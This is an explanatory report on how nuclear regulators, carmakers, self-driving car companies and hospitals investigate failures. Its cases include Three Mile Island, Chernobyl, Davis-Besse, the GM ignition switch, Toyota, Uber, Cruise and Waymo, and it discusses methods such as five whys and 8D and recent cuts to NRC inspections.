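The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the regulation of reactors in 1975. Operators must telephone the NRC within hours about the more serious events, and must send it a written report on most reportable events within 60 days. The report gives the cause (if the operator knows it), the planned corrective actions and any similar events at the same plant. The NRC publishes these reports.

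Most problems fall below that threshold and go into the plant's corrective action programme, where any worker can report anything from a dripping valve to a confusing procedure. A plant may collect several thousand reports a year. Staff grade each one, and only the most serious get a full root cause analysis. For those, analysts also check whether the same fault exists elsewhere and whether the same cause could have produced different faults. If a valve jams because someone bought the wrong grease, analysts look for other valves with that grease, and then for other purchasing mistakes.

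The grading saves effort but makes the first judgement very important. *Reduce Cumulative Impact from the Corrective Action Program*, published by the industry's trade association, NEI, recommends removing some administrative requirements to reduce the work further. That could help staff find the reports that matter, provided they do not also drop the questions that would have revealed a connection.

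NRC inspectors then check the programme. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, lists the four checks they were using until this year:

- routine reviews of how the plant runs its programme
- a search for trends every six months
- a closer look at selected problems each year
- a team inspection every two years

Inspectors rate each finding by its importance to safety as Green, White, Yellow or Red, from least to most serious. If a finding is White or above, the NRC carries out a further inspection, in which it examines the operator's root cause analysis and can reject it.

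### Three Mile Island: a lesson that stayed in Ohio

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to let out excess pressure. The valve should have closed within seconds but stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

A light in the control room showed only whether the control circuit was sending current to open the valve. When the light went out, the operators thought the valve had closed. They also saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the system's pressure. Steam was forming elsewhere and pushing water into the tank, but the operators concluded that the system had too much water. Their training had emphasised the danger of filling the tank completely, so they cut back the emergency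 cooling. About half of the reactor core melted, although the containment building held in most of the radioactive material.

Operators at another plant had made the same mistake 18 months earlier. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The water level rose in the same misleading way, and the operators also cut off the emergency cooling. After about 20 minutes they realised what had happened and closed a backup valve. The reactor was new and running at only 9% of full power, so it produced little heat and the fuel was unharmed.

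The valve at Davis-Besse had stuck because its control circuit lacked a relay, and fitting one corrected the direct cause. But operators at any similar plant could misread the water level after a leak of this kind, whatever its cause, so they needed new instructions.

Two engineers at Babcock & Wilcox saw this. Joseph Kelly raised it in November 1977. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, warned that the same actions at full power could well have damaged the fuel. He proposed telling operators when they could safely turn the cooling off. Another department worried that following his proposal might overfill the system. Nobody answered the question, and by March 1979 the company had sent its customers nothing about it. An NRC inspector, James Creswell, had also been pressing his concerns about Davis-Besse. He finally presented them to two of the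 agency's commissioners six days before the accident in Pennsylvania.

Criterion XVI was already nine years old, but it could not have closed this gap by itself. It made each operator responsible for its own plant, and gave no one the job of telling operators in Pennsylvania what had been learned in Ohio. Its scope was also limited, because Appendix B covers only work that affects "safety-related" equipment, according to NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance*. The relief valve was outside that category because operators could close the backup valve behind it. After the accident, NRC planned guidance on extending quality assurance to more equipment.

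President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. It reported in October 1979. The commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but found that their training was inadequate, their procedures were confusing, and more than 100 alarms had sounded in the first few minutes. It also found that neither the industry nor the NRC had a reliable way to learn from earlier events, and that both had come to equate complying with the regulations with being safe.

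The power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Its staff collect reports of events, pick out those that could matter at other plants and send warnings with recommended actions to every plant. They also visit plants to check whether managers have acted on the warnings. Even if Babcock & Wilcox had sent out Dunn's advice, nobody would have checked whether plants followed it. INPO is a private body and keeps its evaluations of individual plants confidential. This may make companies more candid, but people who live near a plant cannot read its evaluation. INPO influences each company mainly through the chief executives of the others, who hear how each plant rates and know that a serious accident at one would damage them all.

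### Chernobyl: the same accident, explained twice

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps. Power surged in the reactor, and explosions destroyed it. Two workers died that night, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within months.

In August, Soviet experts presented their account at a meeting in Vienna. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, based its first report, INSAG-1, largely on that account. INSAG-1 mentioned weaknesses in the reactor's design but attributed the accident mainly to operators breaking their rules. INSAG revised this judgement in 1992 in INSAG-7.

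| What the operators did | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the reactor at about 200 megawatts of heat, well below the 700 planned | A violation | A departure from the test plan, but no rule prohibited it |
| Switched off the emergency cooling system | A violation | It did not affect the accident, though leaving the system off for hours showed a poor attitude to safety |
| Blocked a signal that would have shut the reactor down when the turbine stopped | A violation that removed the last chance to save the reactor | The procedures allowed this at low power |
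| Kept too few control rods in the core | A violation | A violation, but nobody had told the operators that it could make an emergency shutdown dangerous |

The last row depends on how the control rods worked. Each rod had a section that absorbed neutrons, to slow the nuclear reaction, and a graphite section below it. When an operator raised a rod fully, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with a column of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom of the core. Because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, this briefly increased the power there before the absorbing section arrived. With most of the rods raised, pressing the emergency shutdown button could at first increase the reactor's power.

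The reactor had a second weakness. When its cooling water boiled, the steam absorbed fewer neutrons than the water, so the power rose and boiled more water. INSAG-1 had discussed this effect but gave the rods little importance, because the Soviet delegation had not explained the problem with them.

The new evidence came from two Soviet reviews, which INSAG printed with its report. In one, a commission led by Nikolai Shteinberg compared what the operators had done with the rules in force at the time. It reported to the state safety regulator in 1991. The reviews also showed that Soviet engineers had known about the effect of the rods. Tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had revealed it in 1983, and the designers had proposed changes but had not made them by 1986. An accident at a reactor of the same type near Leningrad in 1975 had given an earlier warning, which the authorities did not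 properly share with other plants. This closely resembles what happened after Davis-Besse, though Soviet secrecy made the lesson much harder to pass on.

INSAG-7 still criticised the operators, and the group could not be certain what had started the surge. But the report now gave more weight to the reactor's design and to a poor "safety culture", meaning the priority that people and organisations give to safety. It found poor safety culture among the Soviet designers and regulators as well as at the plant.

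DOE's 2024 standard defines a violation as an action against a requirement that the person knows about. By that definition, several of the "violations" of 1986 were not violations. INSAG's early mistake is understandable, since its experts had little evidence beyond the Soviet account. Valery Legasov, who led the Soviet delegation, was deputy director of the institute that had provided the scientific direction for the reactor's design. That does not mean he was dishonest, but an investigator from that institute was poorly placed to blame it. In 1987, five years before INSAG corrected the list, a Soviet court sentenced three of the plant's senior staff to ten years in prison.

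After the accident, Soviet engineers redesigned the rods in the other reactors of this type and added more absorbing material. These changes were a better guide to the accident's causes than the official explanation, because retraining the operators would have been enough if broken rules had been the only problem.

### Davis-Besse again, 2002

By the late 1990s Davis-Besse had a corrective action programme, a resident NRC inspector and regular visits from INPO. In March 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel found a hole beside one of them. Corrosion had gone through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick to hold in water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. The NRC later estimated that the plant's condition over the previous year had created roughly a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage.

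Water in this type of reactor contains boric acid. It had leaked through a crack in the nozzle, and the acid had attacked the steel for years. Staff had seen and recorded many of the symptoms:

- They found boric acid deposits on the lid during successive shutdowns and did not remove them all.
- Rust-coloured particles clogged the filters of a radiation monitor so often that staff were changing them every few days.
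- Boric acid built up on the air coolers in the containment building, which staff had to clean repeatedly.

They treated these mostly as separate maintenance jobs. Joints above the lid had leaked before, so they already had an explanation for the deposits, and they believed that dry boric acid did little harm to hot metal. Each answer was plausible and gave them a reason to stop investigating. The tacit stop rule is especially dangerous in cases like this, where the familiar cause is real but is not the only one. The rust should have raised more doubt, because leaking joints could explain the acid but not the source of the iron.

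The programme thus had most of the evidence but did not treat it as one significant condition, which would have triggered the stricter duty in Criterion XVI. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, later concluded that managers had put production ahead of safety and done the minimum to meet the regulations. Those priorities would have made it easier to accept the familiar explanation.

NRC missed the hazard too. It had asked plants at risk of cracked nozzles to inspect them by the end of 2001, but let Davis-Besse run until February 2002. In 2004 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that NRC inspectors had known about some of the symptoms but had not recognised what they meant. It also found that NRC had inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer. NRC rated the failure Red and in 2005 proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its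 largest up to then.

### What DOE changed in 2024

NRC regulates commercial reactors, while DOE sets the rules for its own nuclear sites. DOE's *Occurrence Reporting Causal Analysis* (2011) was mainly a guide to coding the causes of events that sites had to report. The 2024 standard that replaced it also covers accident investigations and problems that contractors find in their own work, and it explains methods of analysis. It imposes no new requirements, but a contract or another DOE order can make its contents binding.

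The largest changes concern human error. DOE replaced all seven of its codes for skill-based errors, such as slips in routine work, with seven new ones. It also replaced five codes for rule-based errors, in which someone applies the wrong rule to a situation, with ten. Other parts of the catalogue now prompt analysts to connect a person's error with the management problems behind it. DOE kept the retired codes on file and matched them to new ones where possible, so analysts can still follow trends across the change.

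The standard treats an incident as the end of a chain. Weaknesses in the organisation create conditions that make errors likely and also weaken the safeguards, and then someone's action triggers the incident. At Three Mile Island, for example, the organisational weakness was the lack of any way to share the lesson from Davis-Besse, and the misleading light made an error likely. The Kemeny Commission found much the same in 1979, so the idea was not new, but analysts at DOE sites now have codes that fit it better.

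The standard lists a method that would have suited Davis-Besse in 2002, the "missed opportunity matrix". Analysts record each occasion when someone could have discovered a problem, and what would probably have happened if they had. The method assumes that people would have corrected the problem once they had identified it, but the two engineers at Babcock & Wilcox identified a problem that went uncorrected.

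### Fewer inspections in 2026

NRC has begun to check plants less often. The ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law, required it to make oversight more efficient, and a presidential order of May 2025 required it to reduce unnecessary burdens. In February 2026 King, NRC's executive director for operations, proposed cutting routine inspection at a typical site from 2,018 to 1,245 hours a year. He also proposed ending the regular team inspection of corrective action programmes and having the inspectors based at each plant do that work instead.

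The commissioners approved most of the plan on 25 March but kept the team inspection. It will take place every three years instead of two, with two fewer inspectors and a narrower scope (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* gives the total cut in inspection hours as 38%, including changes made in 2025 and others still proposed for security.

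The case for the cuts is based on the plants' good safety record. King reports that the number of events that could have been steps towards core damage has fallen by about 60% in 25 years, and that unplanned reactor shutdowns have roughly halved since the early 2000s. The review also looked at ten years of findings about how plants identify and resolve problems. Inspectors had made 972, more than under any other procedure, but only 12 were White. They made those 12 during their daily work or when following up particular issues, and none during the team inspection.

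This is reasonable evidence that the team inspection was a poor way to find serious problems. It is weaker evidence that plants need less checking overall, because unnoticed hazards do not appear in the figures. Davis-Besse also had a good record before 2002. King's own list of drawbacks includes missing hidden problems and noticing early signs of declining safety later. An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had found problems the plants had missed, some of them significant.

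Two of the smaller changes are directly relevant to the 2002 case. One reduces the time inspectors spend on boric acid corrosion. Many plants have since fitted new reactor lids with more resistant nozzles, so the risk is probably lower now. The other raises the threshold for publishing a finding. Inspectors will generally need to show an actual effect on safety, and a reduced safety margin will count as minor if the equipment can still work. Plants must still correct minor violations. But the clogged filters and rust in 1999 would probably have fallen below this threshold, and outsiders will have fewer published findings to search for patterns.

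Criterion XVI remains in force, though some future plants may be able to choose a different rule. In July 2026 NRC proposed Appendix T, a voluntary alternative to Appendix B. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) says Appendix T would match quality requirements to the importance of each piece of equipment and remove NRC's oversight of suppliers "when appropriate". That oversight currently includes Criterion XVI. NRC's *10 CFR 50 Appendix B Notices of Nonconformance (NON) and Violation (NOV)* lists notices about corrective action that followed 2024 inspections of two suppliers, Westinghouse and Energy Steel. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commissioners to review a final version of the proposal around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

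## How do carmakers and regulators trace defects, including those of self-driving cars?

Carmakers took up root cause analysis to keep their production lines running, whereas nuclear operators must look for causes because a single failure at a reactor could be catastrophic. A factory repeats the same operations thousands of times, so an unexplained fault usually comes back, and engineers can often tell within weeks whether their explanation was right.

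### Five whys on the factory floor

Taiichi Ohno, the engineer who led the development of Toyota's production system, illustrated the five whys with a machine that had stopped:

1. Why did the machine stop? An overload blew the fuse.
2. Why was there an overload? The bearing had too little lubrication.
3. Why did it have too little? The lubrication pump was not pumping enough oil.
4. Why not? The pump's shaft was worn.
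5. Why was it worn? The pump had no strainer, so metal scrap got in.

A new fuse would have restarted the machine, and a new shaft would have kept it running longer, but Ohno expected the trouble to return within months in either case unless a strainer kept the scrap out.

The method suits this kind of fault because the workers can check every answer. They can look at the fuse, feel the bearing and take the pump apart. After fitting a strainer, they can see whether the next shaft wears out too. If they were wrong, the machine stops again and they lose a few hours.

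The method's main weakness is that it follows only one chain of causes. The pump had no strainer, but something nearby was also shedding scrap, and nobody had noticed the falling flow of oil. An analyst could ask a separate series of whys about each of these. The problem is worse when an accident needs two failures at once. If an analyst asked five whys about the water tank in Bell's fault tree, the answers would lead to either the faulty burner control or the stuck relief valve, although the tank bursts only if both fail.

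The questioning also stops where the analyst's knowledge stops, so a mechanic who had never seen a strainer might say that the shaft was worn because it was old. In *The problem with '5 whys'* (2017), the healthcare researcher Alan Card criticised a popular teaching example in which analysts trace damage to the Washington Monument from harsh cleaning to bird droppings, then to the spiders the birds ate, the insects the spiders ate, and the evening lights that attracted the insects. Card found that the real study concerned the Lincoln Memorial, that water did more damage than chemicals, and that the authorities tried turning the lights on later but gave up after visitors complained. The chain sounds convincing because each answer follows from the last, but the answers can still be false.

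### Fishbones and eight disciplines

Kaoru Ishikawa, a Japanese specialist in quality control, devised a diagram in the 1940s that makes a team consider several possible causes. The problem goes at the head of a fish skeleton, and each large bone is a category of cause, typically people, machines, materials and methods. For Ohno's machine, the team might write "no strainer" on the machine bone and "nobody checks the oil flow" on the methods bone. The diagram helps people avoid settling on the first explanation, but it only collects suggestions, so the team still needs evidence for each one. Unlike a fault tree, it also doesn't show which causes have to combine to produce the problem.

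Ford put analysis and correction into a single procedure in a 1987 manual. Its eight disciplines (8D) are:

1. Form a team that knows the product and the process.
2. Describe the problem in measurable terms.
3. Protect customers from faulty parts while the work continues.
4. Find the root cause and the "escape point", the earliest check that should have caught the fault.
5. Choose permanent corrective actions.
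6. Carry them out and confirm that they work.
7. Change procedures so that similar faults do not arise elsewhere.
8. Recognise the team's work.

Carmakers now often ask a supplier for an 8D report after receiving faulty parts. Its most useful addition to the five whys is the escape point, because the team has to explain why nobody stopped the fault as well as how it arose. An 8D report on the Mars Climate Orbiter would have covered both the units error and the missed software test. But the procedure depends on its second step, describing the problem. If engineers describe it wrongly, they may never look for the cause that matters.

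### General Motors and the unchanged part number

General Motors (GM) made this mistake with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This stalled the engine, cut the power steering and disabled the airbags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, more than a decade after an engineer had approved the switch. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

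US law requires a carmaker to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, within five working days of deciding that a vehicle has a safety defect. The carmaker must then repair it for free. These duties depend on the company recognising the defect. GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the company took so long to recognise the defect in its ignition switches. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*, his team interviewed more than 230 people and reviewed over 41 million documents.

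In 2002 Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, approved it even though it took less force to turn than GM's specification required. Drivers soon reported that their cars were stalling. GM's engineers treated the stalling as a matter of "customer convenience", because a driver could still steer and brake a stalled car, though with more effort. They did not realise that the airbags would not inflate when the key was out of "run". GM had designed the airbags this way so that they would not injure people in a parked car.

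*Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) explains that a committee that considered changes to the cars deliberately included engineers who worked on different vehicle systems, so that they would recognise when a problem in one affected another. None of them noticed the connection, and the company rejected possible repairs partly because of their cost.

In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, so GM's records showed the same switch in cars built before and after the change. This hid the kind of difference that investigators look for in change analysis. A GM engineer noticed that the airbag failures stopped after the 2007 model year and wondered whether the switch had changed, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). It had, but when GM asked DeGiorgio in 2009, he said he had made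 no change, and the part number seemed to confirm this. DeGiorgio later said he did not remember approving the change.

Brooke Melton died in a 2010 crash in Georgia, and her parents sued GM. In 2013 their expert found the difference by taking apart an old switch and a new one with the same part number. Brian Stouffer, a GM engineer, had by then spent nearly two years investigating the problem. Insurance Journal (2014) reports that he learned the date of the change in the last phase of his inquiry, from e-mails sent by the supplier, Delphi. It adds that a handful of other GM engineers had received copies of e-mails about the new part years before.

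The part number explains much of the delay after 2007, but not the delay before it. If engineers had understood in 2005 that a stalled Cobalt's airbags would not deploy, they could have recalled the car without comparing any records. A Wisconsin state trooper worked out this connection in 2007 while investigating a fatal crash, and GM had his report on file. NHTSA considered investigating the airbags in 2007 and 2010, but both times decided the data did not show a clear enough trend.

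Valukas was chairman of Jenner & Block, GM's outside law firm, so he was not a fully independent investigator (Insurance Journal, *GM Report Uncovers 11 Years of Mishandling Ignition Switch*, 2014). In an open letter, the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, called his report "a corporate defense against criminal charges". It said he had left out evidence that senior managers already regarded stalling as a safety defect. If so, he gave too much weight to the engineers' misunderstanding and too little to the managers' decisions.

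GM dismissed 15 employees and changed its procedures so that no one could order a part change alone. The new procedures protect against another unrecorded change, but the inquiry had not looked for other parts that already had the same problem. Mark Reuss, GM's head of product development, acknowledged this in WardsAuto's *GM Pledges to Fix Safety 'Failures,' But Questions Remain*. By then, GM was recalling millions of other cars, partly because of uncertainty about other parts.

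### Toyota and the fault nobody could rule out

In August 2009 a Lexus sped out of control near San Diego, killing an off-duty police officer and three members of his family. A floor mat meant for another model had trapped the accelerator pedal. Toyota recalled millions of cars because of floor mats and then because of pedals that stuck, but some drivers reported sudden acceleration that neither fault seemed to explain. Toyota's critics suspected a software fault. An expert could measure the force needed to turn GM's switch, but a software fault can disappear when the engine is switched off.

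In these cars, a computer opened the throttle in response to an electrical signal from the pedal. NHTSA asked NASA to look for a fault in this system. NASA's engineers reviewed the 2005 Camry's software, exposed cars to electromagnetic interference and examined pedals from cars whose owners had complained. They found that tiny filaments of tin could grow inside some pedal sensors and create a short circuit. But the throttle would open wide without an error code only if two particular faults occurred together, and the engineers found no evidence that this had happened on the road.

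NASA reported in February 2011 that it had not found an electronic cause, but warned that nobody could prove such a complex system was free of one. Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, left out the warning and announced that no electronic cause existed. NHTSA also had evidence that drivers were pressing the wrong pedal, since data recorders from more than half of 58 crashed cars showed no braking. Critics replied that the recorders relied on the electronics under suspicion.

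The dispute reached an Oklahoma jury in 2013, in a case about a 2005 Camry that crashed, killing a passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software engineer hired by the plaintiffs, had studied the code for longer than NASA had. He testified that one corrupted bit of memory could stop the part of the program that controlled the throttle and disable several safeguards against that failure. He also said that the Camry's memory lacked the error correction that NASA believed it had. The jury awarded $3 million in damages, and Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

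Toyota maintained that nobody had shown that the fault occurred in that car. Barr's testimony was good evidence that the design was weaker than NASA had assumed, but much poorer evidence of what caused the crash. In 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had misled the public, but the charge concerned the mats and sticking pedals.

Toyota could make its cars safer without resolving the dispute. It began fitting software that closes the throttle when the driver presses the brake and accelerator together. This helps if a floor mat or a sticking pedal is the cause, and it may also help with a software fault, unless the fault also disables the safeguard.

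### Uber in Tempe, 2018

In a self-driving car, software also has to identify what is on the road and predict where it will go. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. A safety operator was behind the wheel. The NTSB investigated, and reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data:

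| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | It calculates that a collision is imminent, but holds back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The car begins to slow down and sounds an alarm |
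| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, and with them the evidence that she was moving across the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent sudden braking after false alarms, and relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. It had also turned off Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The effect of the delay can be roughly calculated. The car was travelling at about 44 mph. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed about 28 metres to stop, a distance it covered in 1.4 seconds at its original speed. Without the delay, braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have been just too late to avoid her, but the car would have hit her at about 17 mph instead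 of 39.

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been watching a television programme on her phone and looked away from the road for about a third of the trip. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the self-driving system. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk.

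The NTSB did not name the software errors in its probable cause. It had some reason to leave them out, because everyone knew that a test system would make mistakes and the operator was there to catch them. But people are bad at watching for failures that seldom happen. Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one the previous autumn, and it rarely checked the recordings that would have shown Vasquez using her phone. If Uber had only replaced her, the next operator would have had the same dull job and as little supervision.

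Uber later removed the one-second delay, kept Volvo's braking switched on, brought back the second operator and set up a safety department. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a GM subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her. The taxi stopped, then pulled over towards the kerb with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

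Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering firm, to find the technical cause. Exponent concluded that the software had mistaken a frontal collision for a side impact and had lost track of the pedestrian. The car was programmed to move out of traffic after a minor collision, which is reasonable unless someone is under the car. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software so that they would stay still after this kind of crash.

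By then California had suspended Cruise's permits for another reason. The day after the crash, Cruise's staff had shown regulators a video of it without telling them about the dragging. The staff expected regulators to see the dragging in the video, but a poor internet connection may have kept some viewers from seeing all of it. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

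Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate its dealings with regulators, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude, but said the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Cruise's admission in November 2024 that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, having already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

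The new software could not fix the company's failure to tell regulators what had happened. That failure is a separate hazard, because regulators who see only part of the evidence cannot judge whether the company has found the right cause.

### Waymo's repeated recalls

Alphabet's Waymo is the leading operator of paid robotaxi rides in the United States. Its cars began passing stopped school buses in September 2025. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that December and explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

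The software already had a feature to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. As with Cruise, software meant to keep the road clear moved a car that should have stayed where it was. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October and updated every car between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour, but no collisions.

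Waymo's software recalls can be much faster than replacing millions of ignition switches, because the company owns its cars and can update them all remotely. But an update helps only if it addresses the right causes. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also records that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

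The same violation happened here in a different way. The November update was supposed to keep the car from prioritizing clearing the road, but this time the car drove on after a wrong answer. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstated the findings in its headline, because the NTSB had published only preliminary facts and had not determined the probable cause. Investigators still need to establish what the assistant could see and why one mistaken answer was enough to send the car past the bus.

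The NTSB has since added an incident from 25 March to the investigation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety who testified against Toyota in the Oklahoma case, wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that he expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

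In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has improved the software further and has received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because police do not see every violation and schools were closed for much of the summer.

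Problems in construction zones have followed a similar pattern. In April 2026 six Waymo cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about planned closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the behaviour to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, changed the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

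Between 1 October and 9 November, Waymo recorded 11 more incidents in closed lanes. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November and noted that the latest incidents had come after corrective actions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide. On 19 November it filed another recall for closed lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company is still working on a permanent remedy.

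The other recall filed that day concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November.

The bus's stop arm, the row of cones and the officer's hand signal in these cases all temporarily overrode the usual rules of the road. Waymo's cars may therefore have a broader weakness in recognising such changes and continuing to obey them, which fixes for individual situations would not remove. Nobody has established this, and the causes Waymo has given so far differ. Waymo reported no collisions from the closed-lane incidents and, by its own figures, its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Keeping the cars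 off freeways is the strongest corrective action so far, because it works even if Waymo has misunderstood the cause.

### What companies have to report

Investigators can analyse only the failures they hear about. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, as well as driver-assistance systems that control both steering and speed. A crash may have to be reported even if the driver had taken over, as long as the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before it.

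NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025, giving companies five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. They previously had one day for many of these. Companies must report less serious crashes involving automated driving systems monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

Waymo had to file such a report after one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The child, who had run out from behind a double-parked car, had minor injuries. Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the report on 28 January, according to NHTSA (2026).

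But the order applies to crashes, so it doesn't cover a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Waymo's own monitoring picked up the first such event on 22 September 2025. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo did not have to file a recall report until it decided, on 2 December, that the behaviour was a safety defect. Pilots can report near misses through aviation's confidential system, but much of the evidence of near misses by self-driving cars stays with the company unless a camera, a passenger or a police officer records it.

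NHTSA is also planning rules for how self-driving cars should behave, with tests to measure that behavior. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that Jonathan Morrison, who runs the agency, hopes to finish them before President Trump's term ends. If the tests included school buses and closed lanes, a company would have to show that its cars could handle both before an incident exposed a problem. NHTSA would still use recalls for individual failures.

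## What happened when hospitals adopted root cause analysis?

Root cause analysis became routine in healthcare, first in the United States and then in much of the world. But a hospital can usually change only its own staff, equipment and rules, while a carmaker that finds a faulty part can replace it in every car it has sold. Thousands of other hospitals may use the same drugs, pumps and software.

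Two cases embarrassed American hospitals in the mid-1990s. Betsy Lehman, a health columnist for the Boston Globe, died in December 1994 after staff at a Boston cancer hospital gave her the full four-day dose of chemotherapy on each of four days. In February 1995, a Florida surgeon amputated the wrong leg of a patient, Willie King.

The Joint Commission, a private body that inspects and accredits US hospitals, probably began in 1995 to require a root cause analysis after a "sentinel event". It now defines this as an event that causes a patient's death, severe harm or permanent harm and does not result mainly from the patient's illness. The Commission's own timeline gives the 1995 date. Its *Sentinel Event Policy* (2026) dates the formal policy to 1996, which is consistent with 1995 if the requirement came first. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues,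 2017) dates the requirement to 1997.

In the early years, a hospital on the Commission's "accreditation watch" had 30 days to submit its analysis, according to Relias Media's *JCAHO clarifies sentinel events, compliance*. Hospitals now have 45 business days. Commission staff review the analyses they receive, but hospitals do not have to report the events. The Commission tells the inspectors who visit hospitals not to search for sentinel events or judge the quality of an analysis. An NRC inspector, by contrast, can select a problem at a nuclear plant and challenge the operator's explanation.

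The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, built a more systematic programme. In 1999 it set up a National Center for Patient Safety under James Bagian, an engineer, doctor and former astronaut. Staff scored each event by how likely it was to recur and how badly it had harmed, or could have harmed, the patient, so a near miss could get a full analysis. The VA's methods spread abroad, and Norway's 2016 national guideline drew on Bagian's work, as Liepelt, Sundal and Kirchhoff explain in *Team experiences of the root cause analysis process after a sentinel event* (2023).

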